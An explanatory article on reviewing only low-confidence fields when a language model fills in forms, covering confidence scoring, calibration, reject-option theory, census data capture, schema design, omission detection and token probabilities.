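# Reviewing only the uncertain fields when a language model fills in a form

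## How field-by-field review works

Field-by-field review is a way of checking forms filled in by a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). The model reads a document and enters values into a fixed set of fields. Another step gives each value a confidence score. People check the values with low scores, and the organisation uses the rest without review. The documents may be invoices, insurance claims, incident records or the case report forms used to record each patient's data in clinical trials.

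Field-by-field review sorts fields rather than whole forms because models get most fields right but still make at least one mistake on many forms. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, tested five models on four kinds of document. When extracting personal details, OpenAI's GPT-5 filled 97.9% of the fields correctly, but only 46% of the documents were correct in every field. An organisation that gave each faulty document a *full read*, in which a person checks every field against the source document, would reread more than half of the documents to correct about one field in fifty.

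### One invoice, start to finish

Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which makes the scoring method in their paper. They illustrate the method with a one-sentence invoice note that records a payment of US$1,530.00 to Brightstone Manufacturing for an invoice dated February 12, 2024.

The form has four *fields*, or slots that each take one answer: vendor, invoice date, total amount and currency. The model receives the document and a *schema*, a machine-readable list of the fields with the type and meaning of each, and returns the completed form. In the example, the vendor and currency are right, but the date is 2024-02-31, which does not exist, and the total is 1530.50, which is fifty cents too high. A schema can make the model enter a number where one is required, but it cannot ensure that the number is correct.

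Each field then gets a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1 meant to show how likely its value is to be correct. There are several ways to produce these scores, and they vary widely in quality. Goh and Mueller ask a language model further questions about the finished form. In this example, their method gives 0.99 for the vendor, 0.98 for the currency, 0.16 for the total and 0.03 for the date.

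The *review threshold* is the score below which a field goes to a person. If the organisation sets it at 0.80, the date and the total are *flagged fields*, which a reviewer sees. The vendor and the currency score at or above the threshold, so they are *accepted fields*, and their values go straight into the accounts. *Coverage* is the share of all fields that are accepted, here two out of four. Businesses hope for much higher coverage. Goh and Mueller write of teams that handle 1–5% of cases by hand and automate the rest, though this is a company's account of what its own product makes possible.

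The reviewer compares the two flagged values with the note and corrects both. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong values shown to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. It is 100% for this invoice but lower in general, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

The last step is the *spot check*. Someone draws accepted fields at random and compares them with their documents to estimate the *accepted-field error rate*, the share of accepted fields that are wrong. The technical literature calls this selective risk. The vendor field on this invoice is correct, but if the model had written the wrong vendor and the score had still been 0.99, no earlier step would have sent the field to a person. The organisation therefore sets an *audit limit* in advance, which is the estimated error rate at which it suspends automatic acceptance.

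Field-by-field review depends on first testing how the scores behave. This requires *labelled fields*, whose correct values people have established independently of the model. The results hold for documents like those tested. When a supplier redesigns its invoices or a hospital starts sending faxes, the change creates a *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the documents on which the scores were tested and those now being processed.

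### Good order, bad numbers

A score can be good in two separate ways, and people who buy or build these systems often run them together.

*Ranking quality* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Engineers call this measure AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match the share of fields that are correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the fields scored 0.9 are correct.

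In an invented example, a model fills in ten fields, six correctly and four incorrectly. The correct fields score 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96, and the incorrect ones score 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92. Every correct field outscores every incorrect one, so the AUROC is 1. But the scores are badly calibrated, because they average about 0.96 when only 60% of the fields are correct. A manager who reads them as probabilities and sets the threshold at 0.90 accepts all ten fields, including the four errors. Checking labelled fields first would show the manager where the errors begin, and they could then set the threshold at 0.955 and accept only the six correct fields.

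If all ten fields had scored 0.60 and six were correct, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which fields to review, because they would all be the same.

Real systems show the first pattern. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) trained a scorer for fields that a language model had extracted from invoices and tested it on 267 of them. The scorer had an AUROC of 0.928 and a calibration error of 0.199, meaning that when the fields were grouped into ten bands by score, the scores differed from the actual share of correct fields by about 20 percentage points on average. Kumar then adjusted the scores using other labelled fields, which reduced the calibration error to 0.034. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.926, because the adjustment rescaled the scores but left their order almost the same. With only 267 fields across ten bands, the second decimal of the calibration error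 is not very reliable, but a fall this large is not noise.

Goh and Mueller call their number a trustworthiness score partly because people associate confidence scores with calibration, while their own aim is to detect errors. The 0.16 on the invoice total is therefore a reason to check the total, but it doesn't mean that totals of this kind are right 16 times in 100.

### Four things that can happen to a field

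A field is either accepted or flagged, and its value is either right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Suppose a batch has 1,000 forms with 20 fields each, for a total of 20,000 fields. These numbers are also invented, for easy arithmetic. The model gets 800 of the fields wrong, or 4%. The threshold flags 3,000 fields, including 640 of the 800 wrong ones.

| | Value right | Value wrong | Total |
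|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16,840 | 160 | 17,000 |
| Flagged | 2,360 | 640 | 3,000 |
| Total | 19,200 | 800 | 20,000 |

Coverage is 85%. The accepted-field error rate is 160 in 17,000, or 0.94%, compared with 4% for the whole batch. The improvement comes entirely from the ranking. If the organisation had picked its 3,000 fields at random, it would have expected to find only 120 of the errors and to leave 4% of the accepted fields wrong.

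The fields that are accepted and right are where the process saves its money: nobody reads them and nobody needed to.

Flagged values that are already correct cost money, because a reviewer has to find the place in the document and compare, 2,360 times, without changing anything. This cost appears in the wage bill, so managers will be constantly tempted to lower the threshold to avoid it. It also means that nearly four out of every five values a reviewer checks need no correction.

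The 640 fields that are both flagged and wrong take the same time to check. Checking them can correct an error, but only if the reviewer notices it.

Reviewers never see the 160 fields that were accepted but wrong, so the payment goes out or the patient's dose enters the trial database, and no one checks it again. These fields account for a fifth of all the model's errors, which the 0.94% figure does not show. A team that judges its process only by what reviewers see will miss them, even though it will learn a good deal about the 640 errors that reach review.

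### Chow's rule and the census

The idea of letting a machine leave an input unclassified is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, developed it at the Burroughs Corporation for machines that read printed characters, which could misread a letter because of worn type or electrical noise. He treated recognition as a problem of minimising expected loss, with a weight for each consequence of a decision, and gave the machine a rejection channel alongside the channels for the characters.

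Highleyman (1962) sets out a simple version of the costs. A wrong reading costs *c*, a rejection costs a smaller amount *c*₀, and a correct reading costs nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's best guess is right. Accepting the guess costs *c*(1 − *p*) on average, and rejecting it costs *c*₀ whatever the truth may be. So the machine should reject when

*c*(1 − *p*) > *c*₀, that is, when 1 − *p* > *c*₀/*c*.

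If a wrong value costs $10 and having a person check a field costs $1, the check costs one tenth as much as the error, so a person should check every field with less than a 90% chance of being right. This calculation optimistically assumes that the person never makes mistakes.

The rule needs *p* to be a true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes of data. The ten-field example above has this problem, because a cost ratio of one tenth gives the threshold of 0.90 that lets all four errors through. Chow also considered minimising errors for a given rate of rejection, which only requires the scores to be in the right order. For example, an organisation whose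 staff can read 3,000 fields a week can send them the 3,000 fields with the lowest scores.

Chow returned to the subject in 1970 with a paper giving a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate, and later researchers tend to start from that paper. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, for instance, credits it with the cost-based model of a classifier that may abstain.

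The 2000 United States census was the largest early trial of the principle on forms. From 1960 to 1990, the Census Bureau used a device that read filled-in marks from microfilm. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census 2000 Data Capture System Requirements Study* (2002) reports that the bureau looked into character recognition because of the clerical labour this device still required in 1990. Reading handwriting by machine could reduce the payroll. Route Fifty's *Advanced OCR system will capture Census 2000* (1998) describes a $49 million contract with Lockheed Martin and a plan to process about 130 million forms in 100 days with fewer part-time keyers.

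The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census 2000 Data Capture* (2004) describes how software read the handwriting on 152 million scanned forms. When the software had low confidence in a field, it sent the image to a human keyer. Much as on a modern review screen, the keyer saw a "snippet" of the form with the cursor already on that field. The keyer retyped the entire field because trials had shown that retyping only the doubtful characters would be faster but less accurate. Fields read with high confidence went to keyers only for quality assurance, an early form of the spot check. Census documentation on Social Explorer adds that values outside their plausible range also went to a keyer.

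Conklin (2003), in *Evaluation of the Quality of the Data Capture System*, measured the results for the bureau on a sample of about 1.5 million forms. The software accepted 24,857,562 of 31,523,300 handwritten fields, a coverage of 78.9%, and the typical error rate among the accepted fields was 1.0% to 1.1%. These figures are approximate because the sample was not representative and the evaluators had to judge what people had meant to write. They are still the best available figures for the method at full scale, and they are close to those for the invented batch of 1,000 forms.

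Conklin also found that the material the machine rejected had a typical error rate of 4.8% to 5.3% after people keyed it, several times the rate for the material the machine accepted. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the keyers, because they got the worst handwriting and some of their errors came from confusing instructions, such as a rule to fill certain fields with a row of eights. Still, a field can be wrong even after a person has keyed it.

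Many flagged fields were also correct. The U.S. Census Bureau notes that low-confidence readings "were often correct", and Conklin found that names were sent to keyers needlessly more often than other fields, especially the middle initials of people far down the household list. Commercial accounts tend not to mention this. TDWI's *How Accurate Is Your Data* (2018), an article for data managers, recommends setting a threshold for each type of field and manually reviewing whatever falls below it, and describes the data below the threshold as "probably inaccurate". In the invented batch, 79% of the data below the threshold are accurate. A field with a low score is more likely to be wrong than the fields around it, but it may still be more likely right than wrong.

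### What language models changed

The census software had to decide which characters were on the paper. Language models must also infer answers, since many forms require information that isn't written down explicitly. In one of Goh and Mueller's test sets, the model must report facts about data tables, such as the number of rows and the smallest value in a column. In others, it must choose among several dates or decide whether a named company belongs in a given field. The model's errors in these tests were typically confusing similar items, linking unrelated things, and drawing wrong conclusions from text it had read correctly. A keyer with a snippet of the page could not have caught most of these errors, because the characters in the snippet would have been right.

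Researchers disagree somewhat about what now causes the errors. Kumar attributes them to the document rather than the model, because a blurred scan yields garbled text that the model then copies with high confidence. In his tests, measures of scan readability predicted errors better than the model's own probabilities. But Goh and Mueller gave their models clean text, and GPT-5 still got about 5% of the fields wrong in financial news and 23% in insurance claims. (The second figure is harsh, since each claim had only four main fields, each with several parts.) Poor scans therefore explain much of the error on real invoices, but they cannot be the only cause.

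The other change is that a language model writes plausible values for missing information. Older machines also found content where there was none; Conklin lists stray marks read as writing among the census system's errors. But a stray mark usually produces nonsense, which is easy to spot in a name field. A language model asked for a purchase order number on an invoice that has none may supply one with the right format and length.

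Kumar traces this to the form itself. He had a model read the same documents with two different prompts. When asked for the value of a named field, the model tended to produce an answer whether or not the document contained one. When asked to scan the document and list what it found, it tended to overlook fields that did not stand out on the page. A value that only the first prompt produced was therefore suspect. Kumar considers a silently wrong entry more dangerous than a visibly missing one, and for the review process he is surely right. A reviewer can see that a blank cell needs checking, but an invented purchase order number looks finished, and a reviewer who doubts it has to search the whole invoice to confirm that it isn't there.

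## Preparing the form so that each answer can be checked

An invented purchase order number is hard to check partly because the form gives only the number. The form's designer can ask the model for more, such as the words it took the value from and where they appear on the page. The designer also has to define what counts as an error in each field. Both decisions come before any confidence score, because nobody can test a score without knowing which fields are wrong.

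### What counts as correct

*Copied text*, such as a name or an invoice number, is correct if it matches the document, so a checker can compare it with the page. The designer has to decide how close the match must be. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) includes a scoring rule in the schema for every field. Identifiers must match exactly, "ABC Corp" may stand for "ABC Corporation", and amounts may differ by up to 0.1% under the standard setting. That setting would accept the fifty-cent error in the Brightstone total from the previous section, which may be fine for a market survey, but an accounts department would want an exact match.

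*Normalised values* are copied values converted to a standard format, as when "12 February 2024" becomes 2024-02-12. They are correct if they mean the same thing as the original. This is difficult to check when the original has two possible meanings. For example, 03/04/2024 is 4 March in the United States and 3 April in most of Europe, and both conversions give a valid date. The schema therefore has to specify the convention, and the checker has to see the original characters.

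*Categories* are correct if the document fits the definition of the chosen option, so the checker needs the definitions as well as the document. Even a tick box needs a rule for which answers count as correct. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026; a separate benchmark with the same name) accepts either "false" or a blank for an unticked box on some scanned forms, because the printed layout makes a single strict reading unfair.

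*Calculated values* can be wrong because of the inputs or the arithmetic. It is safer to have the model extract the inputs and an ordinary program do the calculation. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* (Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of work at a memory clinic in Bonn. A language model extracted facts from consultation reports, such as a cognitive test score, and a program applied the rules on who could receive lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug. If a result is wrong, a checker can see whether the model misread the report or the rule was badly written.

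*Judgements*, such as the severity of an incident, have no matching text on the page. The best available standard is what informed people conclude when they apply the same definition, though they may disagree.

The definitions of a field and a match can greatly change an error rate. When Ferguson and colleagues had six models extract sports results, 90% of the outputs were valid forms but only 12.5% of the fields passed. The scoring penalised faults in the structure of the nested athlete records even where most of the individual values were right. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the supplier explains what it counted as a field and as a match.

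Zhang and colleagues have a good way to find bad definitions before a form is used. They ran several extraction systems on the same documents and looked at each disagreement. If more than one reading of a field was defensible, they attributed the disagreement to the schema and rewrote the field's description, adding alternative labels, format requirements, hints about where to look and warnings about similar fields. They repeated this until the systems converged. Systems can still agree on a wrong answer, especially if they share an underlying model, so a person has to check some of the agreements too.

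The reference answers may also be wrong. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark of structured extraction, includes 91 documents (5%) that none of 18 models filled in perfectly. The paper attributes this largely to mistakes in its answer key.

### One field in full

Suppose an invoice gives its date and the words "Payment terms: net 30 days" but no due date. The schema might describe the due-date field like this: "Date by which payment is due, as YYYY-MM-DD. Sometimes labelled 'pay by'. Not the invoice date or the delivery date. If the invoice gives only a payment term, count from the invoice date." A full entry has five parts: the field's meaning, its format, other labels for it, values it could be confused with, and a rule for working out the answer when the document doesn't state it.

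| Part | Entry | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2024-03-13 | Whether the date exists and falls after the invoice date |
| Status | Inferred | Whether to expect this date on the page |
| Quotations | "Invoice date: 12 February 2024"; "Payment terms: net 30 days" | Whether both passages are in the document |
| Location | Page 1, top right; page 1, foot | Whether the passages are where the entry places them |
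| Reason | 30 days after the invoice date | Whether the step from quotation to value holds |

The status can be *stated*, *inferred*, *not stated* or *unreadable*. A stated value should appear in the quotation, which a program can test. To check an inferred value, a person or a program has to redo the inference. If the value is unreadable, the reviewer needs a better copy of the document, and if it is not stated, the reviewer may need to ask the supplier.

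Miklitz and colleagues required a value, a short reason and a verbatim quotation for every item. On 99 reports not used in development, the system put 94% of patients in the right eligibility class, compared with 80% for a system that extracted the facts with hand-written rules. Most of its six errors came from misapplying the criteria, such as counting psoriasis as an excluding immune disorder or treating a depression score of 13 as major depression. The quotations behind such errors can be accurate, but they still help because a clinician who sees "psoriasis" beside "excluded" can spot the mistake in seconds.

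Locations are harder to get. In tests by Zhang and colleagues in June and July 2026, the general-purpose models and coding agents returned no locations by default. The best specialised product scored 84.9% on a combined measure of correct value and correct page, but only 46.4% when it also had to mark the right words. Zhang and colleagues work for the company that makes that product. Their word-level test is also strict, because the marked box must substantially overlap the true one. Still, a designer can expect a correct page number more confidently than a correct highlight. A location can be wrong when the value is right, so values and locations need separate scores.

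The reason is the weakest part of the entry as evidence. A program can search the document for a quotation, but the document can't be used to confirm that the model followed the steps it describes. A language model writes by continuing from the text already there, so if the form asks for the value first, the model can write a sensible justification for a wrong answer. Asking for the reason first does not prove that the value depended on it. A reviewer can still check whether the reason is correct (30 days after 12 February 2024 is 13 March), although a fluent explanation may make some reviewers less careful.

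These extra parts make the output much longer. Twenty fields with five parts each come to a hundred items. Ferguson and colleagues found that the amount of text a model had to produce predicted failure better than the length of the document. None of their six models returned a valid form for a schema with 369 fields. The providers' strict output modes, which are supposed to guarantee valid forms, reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected complicated schemas. Newer models have replaced those six, but splitting a long form is still an easy precaution. Miklitz and colleagues split theirs into four groups of questions.

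### Checks that need no model

Once the entry has these parts, an ordinary program can test several things at almost no cost:

- The quotation appears in the document, apart from differences in spacing and line breaks.
- A value marked "stated" appears in its quotation, after any change of format.
- The date exists, and related dates come in a possible order.
- The category is on the list.
- The line items add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax equals the total.
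- The parts agree with each other, so that a field marked "not stated" has no value and a field marked "stated" has a quotation.

On the Brightstone invoice, the date rule would have caught the impossible date, and comparing the total with its quotation would have caught the extra fifty cents. A field that breaks a rule can go straight to a person, whatever its score.

The rules can miss errors made when software converts the scan to text, because a program usually searches that text for the quotation. If the software misread a digit and the model copied the mistake, the quotation will match but the value will be wrong. Reviewers should therefore see the page image as well as the text.

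The rules also miss a real value entered in the wrong field. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on images of bank cheques and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 686 false dates alongside 304 correct ones. By contrast, the paper's smaller, specially trained models learned to copy the single date region instead of listing everything on the page that looked like a date. Many of the false dates were presumably real dates printed elsewhere on the cheque, which would pass both the date check and the quotation check. The schema's warnings about similar fields are a better defence here, though they will not stop every such error.

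Adding up the lines can also reveal that some are missing. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty. Across the systems they tested, failures on long documents came mainly from dropping whole records, and the remaining values were often correct. Each remaining line would pass a quotation check, but the sum would fall short of the printed total.

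### When the answer is blank

Most fields have no total that would reveal an omission. "Not stated" is correct if the document contains no answer and wrong if the model overlooked one, and the two cases look identical on a review screen. Because "Not stated" comes with no quotation to check, a reviewer can confirm it only by reading everything in the document that might contain the answer, which is the work that field-by-field review is meant to avoid.

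Miklitz and colleagues noticed this imbalance. Clinicians could easily verify a reason the model reported for excluding a patient, but they could not review one it had missed. The researchers therefore thought the model's tendency to report doubtful findings was desirable. That makes sense for screening patients, but a designer whose form triggers payments may prefer a model that leaves them out.

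A test has to count both missed values and invented ones. Ferguson and colleagues call these omissions and hallucinations, and record them separately because omissions lose true information while hallucinations add false information. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests models on Indian outpatient prescriptions, reports hard-to-read fields separately from clear and absent ones. A blank counts as correct only if the field is absent. If a person could read the faded writing, the benchmark counts the blank as a miss, so skipping difficult entries doesn't raise a model's score.

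Researchers have found that both kinds of mistake are common, and the more frequent one seems to depend on the model and the form. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports that small models found at least 93% of the values in regulatory documents, but only 15–43% of the values they returned were correct. The models filled in fields for which the documents had no answer. Zhang and colleagues also describe invented values as the typical failure on dense forms.

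Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, found the opposite. They built a version of ChatGPT to extract details from health studies and compared its answers with a human reviewer's on 20 papers, ten from each of two systematic reviews. Agreement was 91.45% for one review and 89.31% for the other. The most common error was answering "not specified" when the paper contained the information. The researchers give no count, but they say these errors made up a high proportion of the total, particularly where papers reported only p-values instead of the effect sizes the form required. The tool rarely made up information. When it inserted something wrong, it had usually taken it from elsewhere in the paper, for example by giving the sample size at the start of a study as the size at follow-up.

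These results show that a high agreement rate can hide the kind of error that reviewers of individual values will rarely catch, but they come from twenty papers and an older model, so they cannot establish how often this happens today. The human reviewer was wrong in 18 fields where the tool was right, so people make mistakes on such forms too.

The form also needs to let the model leave any field blank. *PhantomFill* (2026) gives models questions that the source cannot answer and varies only the answer format: free prose, a form in which every field has an "insufficient evidence" or blank option, and a form in which every field is compulsory. Its subtitle states the conclusion, "When the Form Demands an Answer, Language Models Invent One". Because a model could overuse the blank option, the paper includes a control set where definite answers are correct and too many blanks count against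 the model.

### Asking a second model what is missing

One possible remedy is to have a second model compare the completed form with the document and report anything missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this idea in August 2026 on clinical notes that AI tools draft from recorded consultations. The second model, or judge, reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems.

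The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one known error. Their main test set, drawn from 112 consultations, had 293 pairs in which they had removed a fact from the note and 202 in which they had added or altered one. They tested eight judges, one for each combination of three choices: whether the judge checked the note only for accuracy or also for completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

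The first measure was how often a judge rated a flawed note below the matching correct note, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79–0.94 when facts were added or altered and 0.50–0.63 when facts were missing. In real use there is no correct note to compare against, and the results were worse. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no judges flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones.

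The usual fixes did little. Combining a question about completeness, the use of scores and asking eight times raised the paired result from 0.50 to 0.63. The prompt for the judge that the researchers' firm runs in production includes the line "omissions are NOT errors", but deleting that line made detection slightly worse. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of complete notes. The researchers also had a program rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that scored better, but the apparent gains vanished on consultations that the program had not used.

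Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves no text to point at. They build on *AbsenceBench* (2025), which found that models are poor at noticing deleted text even when given the original, but do much better when a marker shows where the text was.

Two methods that replace the open question with a list of specific ones worked better. The first extracts the important facts from the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checks whether the note contains each one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones, cost about $0.45 per note, and identified the missing fact. The second puts the same procedure into a single prompt and lets the model reason. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones for about a tenth of the price, but returned only a score. A judge that had the list but still gave one overall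 score recovered only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate answer for each fact.

Even these methods missed most omissions, and they almost never caught a fact missing from one section if the note included it under another heading. With the same settings, they flagged 22% and 44% of the real notes from commercial products in which earlier reviewers had found no fault. Outside clinicians have not confirmed the omission labels.

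The study did not test form fields, so applying its lessons to forms is partly inference. Forms have a clear advantage over clinical notes because a program can always identify the blank fields, whereas someone reading a note doesn't know where the gap is. A model can therefore be asked a specific question about each blank. For an empty purchase order field, a model that hasn't seen the completed form could list every reference number on the invoice, with a quotation for each, so that a reviewer could check those candidates instead of searching the whole document. The list can miss entries, as Kumar's document-scanning prompt did, so an empty list makes it more likely that the blank is correct but doesn't confirm it.

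### Fields that need judgement

When a field calls for judgement, people first have to establish that there is an answer to check against. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot of this step. The tracker uses a language model to classify reports of harm involving AI systems. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents by severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, broad type of risk and narrower subtype. They then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight models' classifications with the consensus.

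The reviewers often disagreed before that discussion. Their agreement was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the AI Act risk level, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and small disagreements count less than large ones. On severity, cause and broad type, several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On the subtype, the models that fell short of that standard did so by about one incident. The models did much worse on the AI Act level, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict.

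The MIT team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' stated reasons for their AI Act ratings and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five classifications. The team sensibly treated the stated reasons as hints about what to change and measured whether the changes helped. But it developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. MIT plans to keep a separate set of incidents for later checks.

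Ten incidents are enough to reveal a large failure, such as the one on the AI Act level, but too few to rank good models. Each incident changes a result by 10 percentage points. If a model matches the consensus on 8 of 10, the usual 95% interval for its true rate is about 49% to 94%. The severity result uses 100 ratings, but they are ten ratings for each of the same 10 incidents, so they provide less information than 100 separate cases would.

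The comparison also somewhat favors the models, because agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with another individual. In the Bonn study, the two clinicians scored 0.84 against each other on a similar scale, but 0.87 and 0.90 against the consensus they had reached together. The model scored 0.90 against the consensus, matching the better clinician, but 0.82 and 0.80 against the individual clinicians, slightly below their score against each other. MIT warns users that some misclassifications probably remain and that they should treat trends in the data as indicative.

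Clearer definitions can make judgements more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how serious each missing fact was, agreement was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them. The second figure came from a different pair of models and different facts, so the criteria may not explain the whole increase. The form can instead break the judgement into facts that have quotations, such as the number of people injured and whether anyone needed hospital treatment, and apply a written rule to them. If careful reviewers still disagree about the rating, the error rate among accepted fields measures only how far the answers differ from one panel's opinion, and a named person should make the decision.

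## Getting a confidence score for each field

A completed form doesn't show which values are wrong. The cheapest source of a confidence score for each field is the model that filled in the form. An organisation can also run the extraction again, use another model to check the results, measure how legible the page was, or train a small program on past mistakes. These methods find different errors, and some cost many times more than others.

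Kumar tested most of these methods on the same documents. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, extract fields from DocILE, a public set of business invoices with 55 kinds of field. The model got 26.6% of the fields wrong. Kumar trained his own scorer, ExtractConf, on 1,072 fields. Only about 71 of the 267 test values were wrong, so each AUROC from the test has a margin of error of roughly ±0.04. The results can therefore distinguish a good method from a poor one, but they can't reliably rank two good ones.

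### Asking the model for a number

A developer can instruct the model to write a confidence score from 0 to 1 beside each value. This works with any model and adds only a few characters to the output. But the model generates the score the same way it generates a vendor's name, and the score is not calculated from how often the model has been right before.

Kumar asked GPT-4o for a score from 0 to 100 and described what each range of scores should mean. The scores had an AUROC of 0.692. A threshold of 50 would have accepted every field.

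*Automating data extraction in meta-research* (Simsa, Buts and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models. Each model extracted 18 details, such as the sample size and the country of the study, from each of 43 psychology papers. The models gave a quotation and a confidence score from 0 to 1 with each answer, and could write "check" instead of guessing. The table leaves out the "check" answers.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers correct | AUROC |
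|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.921 | 92.6% | 0.767 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.920 | 91.2% | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.911 | 91.0% | 0.630 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.964 | 89.8% | 0.620 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.956 | 89.5% | 0.561 |

GPT-5.2's confidence scores were too low for the answers it was less sure of and too high for the ones it was surest of. These errors cancelled out in the average, which matched its accuracy and made the model look almost perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC of 0.630 means that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, if one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the wrong one would have the higher score nearly a quarter of the time.

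GPT-5 mini wrote "check" for 11% of its answers, far more than any other model. Those flags are useful, but its confidence scores for the remaining answers were only slightly better than guessing. Letting a model write "check" can therefore be more useful than asking it for a numeric score.

Simsa and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence can help reviewers decide what to check first but should not be the only measure of trust. The more accurate models tended to give more informative confidence scores, so scores from later models may be more informative still. However, the study ran each model on each paper only once, and a team that switches models has to test the scores again.

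The confidence a model states for a field can show that it found the question ambiguous. It is least useful when the model misreads something and shows no sign of trouble.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Some providers return the probability of the token the model chose, usually as a logarithm called a *logprob*.

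Suppose a model writes the wrong Brightstone total, 1530.50, as four tokens with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| 0 | 0.98 | −0.020 |
| . | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| 50 | 0.62 | −0.478 |

There are several ways to turn the four numbers into one score. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence, 0.60. Averaging their logarithms gives −0.130, which converts back to a probability of 0.88. Using the lowest of the four gives 0.62. With a review threshold of 0.80, the wrong total would be flagged if the score is the product or the minimum, but accepted if it is the average.

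According to Goh and Mueller, the average is the usual choice, but the longer the value, the less a single uncertain token lowers it. If nine tokens of an address have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.62, the average is 0.94. The product can make long values look too uncertain. A value of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, scores only 0.67. The product and the minimum are suitable for short codes and amounts, but none of the three works very well for long text.

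Token probabilities can mislead even when the arithmetic is sensible, partly because the same value can be worded in many ways. A model might give "net 30" a probability of 0.55 and "30 days" 0.40. Either answer is right, so the 0.55 reflects doubt about phrasing rather than about the payment term. This is less of a problem for dates in a fixed format than for names and descriptions.

Misread scans are more dangerous because a token probability measures only how well the answer follows from the text the model received. If a digit was misread during scanning, the wrong digit can still score close to 1.

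In Kumar's test, the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.705. Goh and Mueller, who scored whole forms, found that averages were informative for some models and poor for others. The probabilities contain more information than their average does. When Kumar trained a classifier on 14 statistics, including the minimum and the spread of the probabilities across two readings of the document, the AUROC rose to 0.880.

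Many current interfaces don't return these probabilities. Goh and Mueller report that Anthropic's models don't expose them, and they had to leave the method out for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, supported settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

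Google's support for returning log probabilities has varied across Gemini models and over time. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message that lists the feature as unsupported on the preview versions of two newer models, although requests had worked earlier. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, got no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but did get them from the older 2.5 Flash. The last two sources are users' reports, and access can change suddenly, so a builder should send a test request before designing a process around the feature.

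Losing a confidence score can do more harm than never having had one, because review rules that depend on it can stop working unnoticed. Extend, a company that sells document extraction, is phasing out its token-probability score, and newer versions of its main product return an empty value instead. Extend's *Confidence Scores* warns that a rule built on the old score "will silently never fire" on current versions. A rule that sends fields below 0.90 to a person would then send none, and the dashboard would show excellent coverage, so a missing score should always count as a low one.

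### Running the extraction again

If the model is guessing, it may give a different value next time. Repeated sampling therefore runs the same extraction several times and scores each value by the share of runs that agree with it. This needs no special access to the model, but five runs cost five times as much as one.

Kumar ran GPT-4o five times with different amounts of randomness and got an AUROC of 0.744, the highest of the three simple methods but within the margin of error of the others.

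Five runs allow only six scores: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If 17,000 of the 20,000 fields in a batch score 1, the organisation can accept all 17,000 or none of them, because the score doesn't rank them. Ten runs would allow eleven scores but cost twice as much.

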